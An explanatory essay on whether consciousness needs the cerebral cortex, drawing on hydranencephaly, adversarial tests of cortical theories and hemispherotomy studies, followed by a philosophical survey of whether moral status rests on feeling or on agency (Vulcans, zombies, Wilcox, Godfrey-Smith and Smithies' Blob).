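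Merker's main human evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, in which an event such as a stroke destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth and fluid fills the space. He joined an internet group for parents of these children and read more than 26,000 of their messages. He also spent a week with five of the families and filmed the children for four hours. The children smiled and laughed, and they cried or arched their backs when displeased. They preferred certain toys, tunes and people. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or pressed switches to start a favourite toy. In the only published study of such children in good conditions, Alan Shewmon and colleagues (1999) judged all four of their subjects to be conscious.

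Most of these children have some cortex left, usually at the back of the brain, where it would normally serve vision. Yet their hearing is usually good and their sight often poor, although the cortex for hearing hardly ever survives. If the remnants were responsible for their behaviour, the children should see better than they hear. This is a strong argument that the brainstem handles their responses to sound. The remnants could still contribute to experience, since visual cortex could do something other than guide responses.

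A more basic objection is that the behaviour may not involve any feeling. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a post on a philosophy blog, accepts that the children are awake, respond to things and express preferences, but says it is hard to tell whether they experience anything because they cannot report it. The post suggests checking whether they have the sleep phases in which other people dream. This would be worth knowing, but the brainstem helps produce those phases and might do so without any dreams.

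Smiles are weak evidence of feeling, as are the mouth movements of rats with a disconnected brainstem. A preference for one particular tune, or pressing a switch to start a toy, is better evidence because the child must have learned it. Learning does not prove feeling, but it would be reckless to treat these children as if they could not suffer.

Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually enter a vegetative state, which seems to count against Merker's view. He replies that such an injury also disrupts parts of the brainstem that normally receive signals from the cortex. Those who locate consciousness in the cortex explain coma after brainstem damage in a similar way, arguing that the damage disrupts the cortex. If damage to either region could end consciousness by disrupting the other, neither coma nor the vegetative state settles the dispute.

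Damasio, Damasio and Tranel suggest a compromise in which basic feelings arise first below the cortex and then again within it, where they can influence decisions and imagination. On this view, a child with hydranencephaly could be in pain without being able to dread the next injection.

If Merker is right, experience can survive the loss of most of the cortex. But the children he describes want things, try to get them and protest when they are unhappy, so they are not examples of feeling without agency or appetite. On his account of what consciousness does, feeling should occur together with agency and appetite.

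### Tests of the cortical theories

Most leading theories place consciousness in the cortex but disagree about which part. In global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the wide sharing of information in the brain, the front of the cortex is especially important. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself in a way that its separate parts could not. The theory's supporters think the main network is probably towards the back of the cortex.

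*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested the two theories against each other. Supporters of each theory agreed in advance what would count as passing or failing, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull.

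Both theories had some success. The researchers could use electrodes towards the back of the brain to tell whether a person was looking at a face or an object with over 95% accuracy, for about as long as the picture lasted. Electrodes at the front gave about 70% accuracy, and only for a few tenths of a second. But supporters of the workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, and the second was generally missing. The activity at the front also carried little information about which way a face was turned, although people could plainly see this. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but those areas did not.

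One result bears on agency. The researchers sometimes asked people to look out for a certain face or object and sometimes for a certain letter or shape, so faces and objects mattered to the task only some of the time. A computer program trained to tell faces from objects using brain activity recorded when neither mattered could still do so when both did. The brain's response to a face therefore did not depend on the person having to do anything about it. This is only modest evidence that consciousness can exist without agency, because everyone in the experiment could act, and the same activity might occur in someone who was not conscious of the face.

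Ferrante and colleagues distinguish each theory's account of what consciousness is from its claim about where in the brain it happens, and they mainly tested the second. A supporter of either theory could respond to an unfavorable result by changing the proposed location and keeping the rest of the theory. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige add that the results also count against other theories that make the same predictions, so the experiment was better at ruling out predictions than at choosing between theories.

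That study could not have shown whether consciousness is located in the cortex or the brainstem, because both theories it tested concern the cortex and every participant had a working brainstem. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for the next round, which will compare the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

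Such experiments also provide little evidence about pain and hunger. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige examined 57 experiments relevant to theories of consciousness. Even by their most generous count, only 6 used anything pleasant or unpleasant. Findings about which brain areas are essential for seeing a face may not apply to feeling a burn.

### Half a cortex cut off from the world

If integrated information theory is right, a piece of cortex could in principle be conscious without receiving any signals or controlling any muscles. Surgeons create something close to this in hemispherotomy, an operation for some children with severe epilepsy that starts on one side of the brain. They cut the connections between the diseased cortex and the rest of the brain so that seizures can no longer spread, but they leave the cortex in the skull with its blood supply, so it stays alive. The isolated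 part may be a single lobe or a whole hemisphere. In some patients it still receives signals about smell, but otherwise it has no contact with the outside world.

The other hemisphere keeps working, and patients wake up, talk and often lead satisfying lives, so half a cortex, together with the structures beneath it, is enough for consciousness. The philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini have asked whether the isolated half might be an "island of awareness", with experiences that nobody else can detect. The patient could not report these experiences, because the hemisphere that controls speech has no access to the isolated one. In Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, the neurologist Theodor Rüber says he imagines any such experience would be like dreaming.

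*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes scans of two young patients. In the isolated hemisphere, areas that normally work together still did so. A computer program classified the pattern of activity as most similar to that of minimally conscious patients.

Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, looked for the default-mode network, a group of brain areas that is most active when people daydream, remember or think about the future. Its connections are weaker in people with disorders of consciousness. The researchers scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy people, but could analyse only eight of the isolated hemispheres because disease had damaged many of them too badly. In those eight, activity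 in the main parts of the network still rose and fell together, much as in healthy people. In two patients also scanned before surgery, a single network spanning both hemispheres had become two separate ones.

In healthy people, when activity in the default-mode network rises, activity in some other brain areas falls. This opposition was much weaker in the isolated hemispheres, which Bauer and colleagues take as a sign that any consciousness there would be reduced. They consider the network necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. It can remain intact in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in a coma, so finding it in an isolated hemisphere does not settle whether that hemisphere has experiences.

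### Sleep-like waves in an awake child

Electrical recordings give a less hopeful picture. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) examined recordings from ten children, made while they were awake, before surgery and again between about six months and three years afterwards. The surgery isolated a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in the other three. Afterwards, slow waves of fewer than two cycles a second, which are typical of deep sleep, dominated the isolated cortex.

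Colombo and colleagues also measured how steeply signal strength fell from slow to fast frequencies. The fall is usually steeper at lower levels of consciousness, and it became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The researchers compared these results with recordings of 44 healthy children who had napped during the session. The steepness in the isolated cortex was between the levels seen in the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while the opposite side of the brain resembled a waking brain. Muscle signals, which distorted one measure in the paralysed volunteers, are unlikely to explain this difference because the researchers excluded the frequencies that muscles affect most.

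However, the isolated cortex was not simply asleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleep, and it lacked spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus. Its activity had also been somewhat slower than the other side's before the operation, probably because of the disease.

Colombo and colleagues conclude that the isolated cortex probably has reduced awareness or none. This is a reasonable inference from slow waves, but people sometimes have experiences while their brains produce slow waves. In studies that woke people from non-REM sleep, they reported a dream after between 12% and 45% of awakenings. Even when woken from the deepest stage, people reported no experience only about 70% of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have strong slow waves while fully awake. Scalp electrodes may also miss a small region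 that is more active than its surroundings.

The two studies examined isolated hemispheres in different patients, but their results are easy to reconcile because a sleeping person's brain has both slow waves and a default-mode network. The slow waves are better evidence about experience, since they at least change a great deal between waking and deep sleep.

### Losing more than input and output

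Surgeons who isolate the cortex from the body also cut it off from the brainstem and thalamus, which normally keep it awake. If an isolated cortex is unconscious, the cause may be the loss of that input rather than the inability to act, so its unconsciousness would not show that experience needs contact with a body that can act.

This loss probably explains the slow waves. The other hemisphere also lost its connections across the brain but kept those from below, and its activity did not slow significantly. Evidence from split-brain patients, who have had only the main bridge between the hemispheres cut, also supports this explanation. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* reports that cutting this bridge in adults was not enough to make one half of the brain sleep while the other stayed awake. An isolated hemisphere may therefore feel nothing for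 the same reason as someone in a coma, and its lack of muscles to control may be irrelevant.

Dreams under ketamine suggest that experience can continue for a while without input or output as long as the cortex stays active. They are weaker evidence that it could continue this way for years.

A better experiment would restore only the arousal signals to an isolated hemisphere, perhaps by supplying the chemicals that the brainstem normally releases. Researchers would then need a test of consciousness that does not depend on behaviour. Colombo and colleagues, and Bauer and colleagues, both suggest the magnetic-pulse test that other researchers tried on people under ketamine.

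If such a hemisphere woke up, it might still have agency. It would still contain areas that plan and prepare movements, so it might try to raise an arm and fail, as Donna Penner did on the operating table. But surgeons also cut its links to the basal ganglia, and damage to the basal ganglia can take away nearly all of a person's drive. The hemisphere would receive no signals from an empty stomach or an injured hand, so any hunger or pain would have to come from within, as in a dream. If it turned out to feel nothing, we would not know which of these losses was responsible. We would also still have to find out whether a hemisphere that did feel something was trying to act.

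## Whether moral status rests on feeling or on agency

If an isolated hemisphere turned out to have experiences, doctors would have to ask whether it has moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake. Most people think that dogs have moral status and cups do not, though breaking a cup may wrong its owner. A dog both feels and acts, so people can agree that it has moral status without agreeing on which of the two is the reason. But if a being could only feel or only act, whether it had moral status would depend on that reason.

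### The view that only feeling counts

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question to ask is "Can they suffer?", and in 1975 Peter Singer argued that a being unable to suffer or enjoy anything has no interests. On this view, often called sentientism, a being has moral status if and only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Part of its appeal is that it explains a lot while assuming little, since the claim that pain is bad for whoever feels it needs no further theory to support it.

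Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, gives a more elaborate defence. He assumes that a being has moral status only if its life can go better or worse for it. He also accepts an idea of Peter Railton's, that what is good for someone must have some connection with what they would find attractive. His argument is roughly this:

1. A being's life can go well or badly for it only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act.
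2. Such attitudes give it reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure or displeasure.
3. So a being with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure has no moral status.

Smithies supports the second premise with Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios without seeing any point in it. Smithies thinks the man has no reason to turn them on because the thought of a playing radio gives him no pleasure.

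### Vulcans

Chalmers rejects sentientism using a thought experiment about creatures he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. His more extreme Vulcans consciously perceive, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They may still want to advance science or help their families, because they judge these goals to be important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's travel, and that a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's.

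He adds an argument about people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why losing the last trace of feeling should make an enormous difference to how much they matter. If they matter much less, then people with muted emotions matter less than excitable people, which is repugnant. This is less of a problem for sentientists than it seems. A very faint heartbeat differs only slightly from none, but that difference can separate the living from the dead. Sentientists can similarly say that having any feelings at all, however faint, is what gives a being something at stake.

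Smithies agrees that killing a Vulcan for convenience would be wrong, but points out that destroying a rainforest for convenience would be wrong too. A rainforest matters because of its effects on others, and perhaps Vulcans matter for the same reason. He also suspects that people picture a Vulcan as a reserved human being. A motorcyclist on a powerful anaesthetic may feel no sensations after a crash and still be pleased to have survived, whereas a Vulcan could not be pleased even about surviving.

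In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) answers the rainforest comparison by supposing that no sentient being values the Vulcans. Killing them to give treats to hamsters still seems wrong to him. This is a good answer, but we may still be imagining someone who would mind dying.

Sentientists can also deny that Vulcans have interests. DeGrazia, whom Shepherd (2024) quotes in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, imagines angels who have no feelings and do what is right because it is right. He doubts that they have interests, since they do not care emotionally whether they succeed. Smithies argues that a Vulcan's belief that science is important cannot by itself give the Vulcan a reason to pursue it, because an unjustified belief gives no reason and a justified one gives only the reasons that already justify it. Chalmers replies that one could say the same of justified beliefs about mathematics,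 and nobody concludes that those must rest on pleasure.

Chalmers seems right that Vulcans can have reasons. A Vulcan doctor who judges that a child's pain is bad has an excellent reason to set the child's broken leg. But it does not follow that setting the leg is good for the doctor, which is the claim Smithies denies.

Mogensen accepts that nothing can benefit or harm a being without feelings, but argues that we can still wrong it. Besides our duties concerning people's welfare, we have duties to respect their authority over their own lives. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's lentil stew, even if the protein would do her good. It is also seriously wrong to kill someone painlessly against their wishes, even if the rest of their life would not be worth living. Mogensen thinks we could owe this kind of respect to an agent who reflects and chooses but feels nothing good or bad,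 even though we would have no duty to make that agent's life better.

This is probably the best explanation of why killing a Vulcan seems wrong. But the duty may not carry over from people to Vulcans, because the housemate would be upset to learn about the meat, while a Vulcan would only disapprove.

Chalmers and Mogensen both raise the possibility that an artificial intelligence could be conscious and have goals without being able to suffer. Sentientists would say such a system has no moral status, but Chalmers worries that treating it as a tool could be a moral catastrophe.

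### From Vulcans to zombies

Shepherd argues that anyone persuaded by the Vulcan case should also doubt that moral status requires consciousness. His test case is the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works just like a human but has no experience. Chalmers would save one conscious human rather than five zombies. He is much less sure about saving one conscious chicken rather than a planet of zombies. In practice he would let the chicken die, partly because he might be wrong about zombies.

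If Vulcans matter and zombies do not, consciousness must contribute something even when none of it feels good or bad. Shepherd has trouble finding that contribution. A creature that experienced only a slight brightness would not seem to matter morally. Adding more neutral experiences doesn't obviously change that, even if they are as rich as the colours that a piece of lab-grown visual cortex might experience. Birch suggests that a Vulcan matters because it consciously registers whether its goals are succeeding. But consciously registering that the sun is setting has no particular value, and Shepherd sees no reason why registering a failed project should be different.

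He thinks the most promising answer is that consciousness puts a being in direct contact with valuable things. But a zombie could also know that self-sacrifice is noble and plan its life accordingly. The simplest explanation of why Vulcans matter may be that they are agents with plans of their own, which is also true of zombies.

Other philosophers reach a similar position without appealing to Vulcans. Carruthers, in *Sympathy and subjectivity*, argues that the most basic mental harm is thwarted agency or desire, not anything felt. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain’t All That*, argues for taking seriously the idea that moral status depends on what a mind can do.

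Shelly Kagan illustrates this with a story about robots that have no experiences. A scientist captures a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother rushes up and begs for its life. Kagan has no doubt that cutting it open would be wrong. Uriah Kriegel thinks only someone badly confused could believe that rearranging metal plates might harm anyone. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, shares Kagan's reaction but doubts that agency explains it. Corporations arguably have aims and act on them, yet people don't grieve for a corporation when a court breaks it up. Mogensen thinks the robots' apparent emotions move us, and that emotions might occur without consciousness. The story is weak evidence in any case, because it is very hard to picture a desperate mother while remembering that she feels nothing.

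One could resist Shepherd's conclusion by saying that agency gives a being moral status only if the being is also conscious. Shepherd calls this ad hoc, and Mogensen worries that it resembles a prejudice against the unconscious. One could also argue that zombies are not agents of the relevant kind. Mogensen suggests that an autonomous agent needs justified beliefs, and that the experience of seeing snow is part of what justifies a belief about a snowy garden. People with blindsight can guess correctly about an object, but they don't seem to have this kind of justification. If Mogensen is right, a zombie may behave exactly like an autonomous agent without being one.

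Someone who is certain that zombies do not matter can also reverse the argument and conclude that agency alone is not what makes Vulcans matter.

### Wilcox's agency account

Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, argues that all and only agents have moral status, and defines agency as the capacity for intentional action. This would exclude any animal that could feel without being an agent, so he tries to show that every sentient being is an agent.

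He argues that a being that finds something pleasant or unpleasant must have some desire or aversion towards it. A desire and a belief together give the being a motive to do something in particular. Animals may not have full beliefs, but a rat's mental map of where food is can take the place of a belief. The animal doesn't have to think about its motives either. A tennis player returns a serve for good reasons that she has no time to consider and may be unable to reconstruct afterwards.

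Wilcox also argues that every agent can feel pleasure. An agent, he argues, must want at least one thing for its own sake, or it would have no motive to pursue anything else. On the theories of pleasure he favours, getting something one wants for its own sake is pleasant. If he is right, Vulcans are impossible. Many philosophers will find this argument hasty, since people often finish a task they thought worthwhile and feel little.

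Wilcox claims that all sentient beings are agents, and he counts mental actions such as doing a sum, so a paralysed being can still be an agent. A harder case is a being in severe pain that has no drive to do anything, even to turn its thoughts elsewhere. If it did not want the pain to stop, Wilcox could reasonably doubt that it was suffering. But suppose it desperately wants the pain to stop, and brain damage has cut this desire off from everything that starts an action, including a mental one. Wilcox says that sentient beings always seem to have some desires that necessarily motivate them, such as desires for food or bodily safety. That is true of the animals we know, but his argument does not show that it must be true of every being that feels. He infers agency from desire by assuming that the being can act on what it wants.

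If such a being is possible, Wilcox's account implies that its agony does not matter morally. By contrast, Smithies considers a similar case, David Lewis's "madman", whose pain does not move him to relieve it. Smithies thinks the pain is surely still bad for the madman, and this is hard to dispute.

If Wilcox replies that the being still wants something for its own sake, which he thinks makes interests morally significant, then the wanting explains why the being matters, and the ability to act is unnecessary. Wilcox answers a related complaint, that his theory is really sentientism, by saying that the two theories imply different duties. Sentientists usually object to interfering with an animal only if the interference makes its life worse. Wilcox thinks that overriding an animal's choices can wrong it even when it is no worse off. This difference is real, but it is about what we owe to agents,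 so it doesn't show that only agents matter.

### Agency without feeling

Wilcox doesn't count a lily growing towards the light as an agent because it has no motives. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, uses "agency" more broadly, to mean that an organism pursues its own good by tracking its surroundings and responding to them. In an experiment he describes, researchers played the sound of a flying bee to evening primroses, and within three minutes the flowers made sweeter nectar, probably to improve their chances of cross-pollination. Godfrey-Smith thinks plants feel nothing, because feeling depends on nervous systems. If he is right, agency in his sense is much more widespread than sentience.

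Some philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum, base ethics on agency but extend it only to sentient animals. This limit is awkward if what matters is that a creature seeks its own good. Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to think that a primrose's good is a different kind of good from an animal's.

Godfrey-Smith thinks agency does not matter at all without sentience, but matters a great deal in complex sentient beings like us, and not only because of how it feels to exercise it. He admits that this view is not very systematic. He accepts that because he thinks people decide where to draw the boundary of moral concern, by trying to value things reasonably, rather than discovering where it lies. The primrose is a good reason to deny that the simplest kind of agency gives moral status. It has little bearing on Vulcans, which reflect on their goals, though Godfrey-Smith doubts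 the thought experiment about them anyway. Delon, in *Agential value*, disagrees with him and treats agency as an independent source of moral status.

Harnad (2022), in *Dale Jamieson on sentience and “agency”*, objects to giving agency a separate role in moral status. By his account, the philosopher Dale Jamieson thinks that moral consideration requires agency as well as sentience. Harnad replies that doing something deliberately means doing it because one feels like it, so only a being that feels can be an agent. Signs that an animal makes choices are then just more evidence that it feels. Without such evidence, he groups it with thermostats, microbes and plants. Given the number of sentient animals that people kill, he finds it "grotesque" to theorise about agency without feeling.

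Harnad's definition excludes unfeeling agents only by reserving the word "agent" for beings that feel. A Vulcan would still pursue its goals, whatever we called it. Harnad's argument also fails to answer Jamieson's position as Harnad describes it. Even if every agent feels, some beings that feel might not be agents, and a rule that required both feeling and agency would leave them out. Harnad needs the claim that feeling is enough for moral consideration, but he asserts it without argument. The example of the being in agony that cannot act supports that claim better than his definition does.

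### Three beings compared

Smithies imagines a creature called the Blob, which drifts along the ocean floor and cannot move itself. It sees red things and thinks "That is red", but it is indifferent to them and to its own survival. Smithies can find nothing that would make its life go better or worse. He adds that, after an accident, he would not prefer a life of experiencing only a monotonous tune stuck in his head to a permanent coma.

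The table compares what five of these philosophers say, or what their theories imply, about whether the Blob and two other beings have moral status.

| | In agony but unable to act, even mentally | Pursues goals but feels no pleasure or pain | Conscious but indifferent to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithies | Yes | No | No |
| Chalmers | Yes | Yes, about as much as a human | Probably, especially if it can think |
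| Mogensen | Yes | Yes, others owe it respect | Little or none |
| Wilcox | No, but he thinks no such being exists | His theory makes it impossible | No |
| Godfrey-Smith | Yes | No | No |

The second column assumes that the being is conscious. If it had no experience, Shepherd would still be tempted to give it moral status, while Chalmers would be inclined not to.

Chalmers is unsure whether a creature that has only flashes of brightness matters morally, but he thinks one capable of conscious thought, like the Blob, probably does. But it is hard to say what anyone could do for the Blob. It would not care whether we kept it alive, and unlike a Vulcan, it has no projects for us to respect.

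No known patient is a Blob, though the woman with akinetic mutism who followed conversations with an "empty" mind came close before she recovered. Smithies, Chalmers and Wilcox all base moral status on what a being has the capacity to feel or do, and she presumably kept those capacities while she was ill. A patient who never recovered would be a harder case, because doctors might not know whether the damage had blocked the capacity to care or destroyed it.
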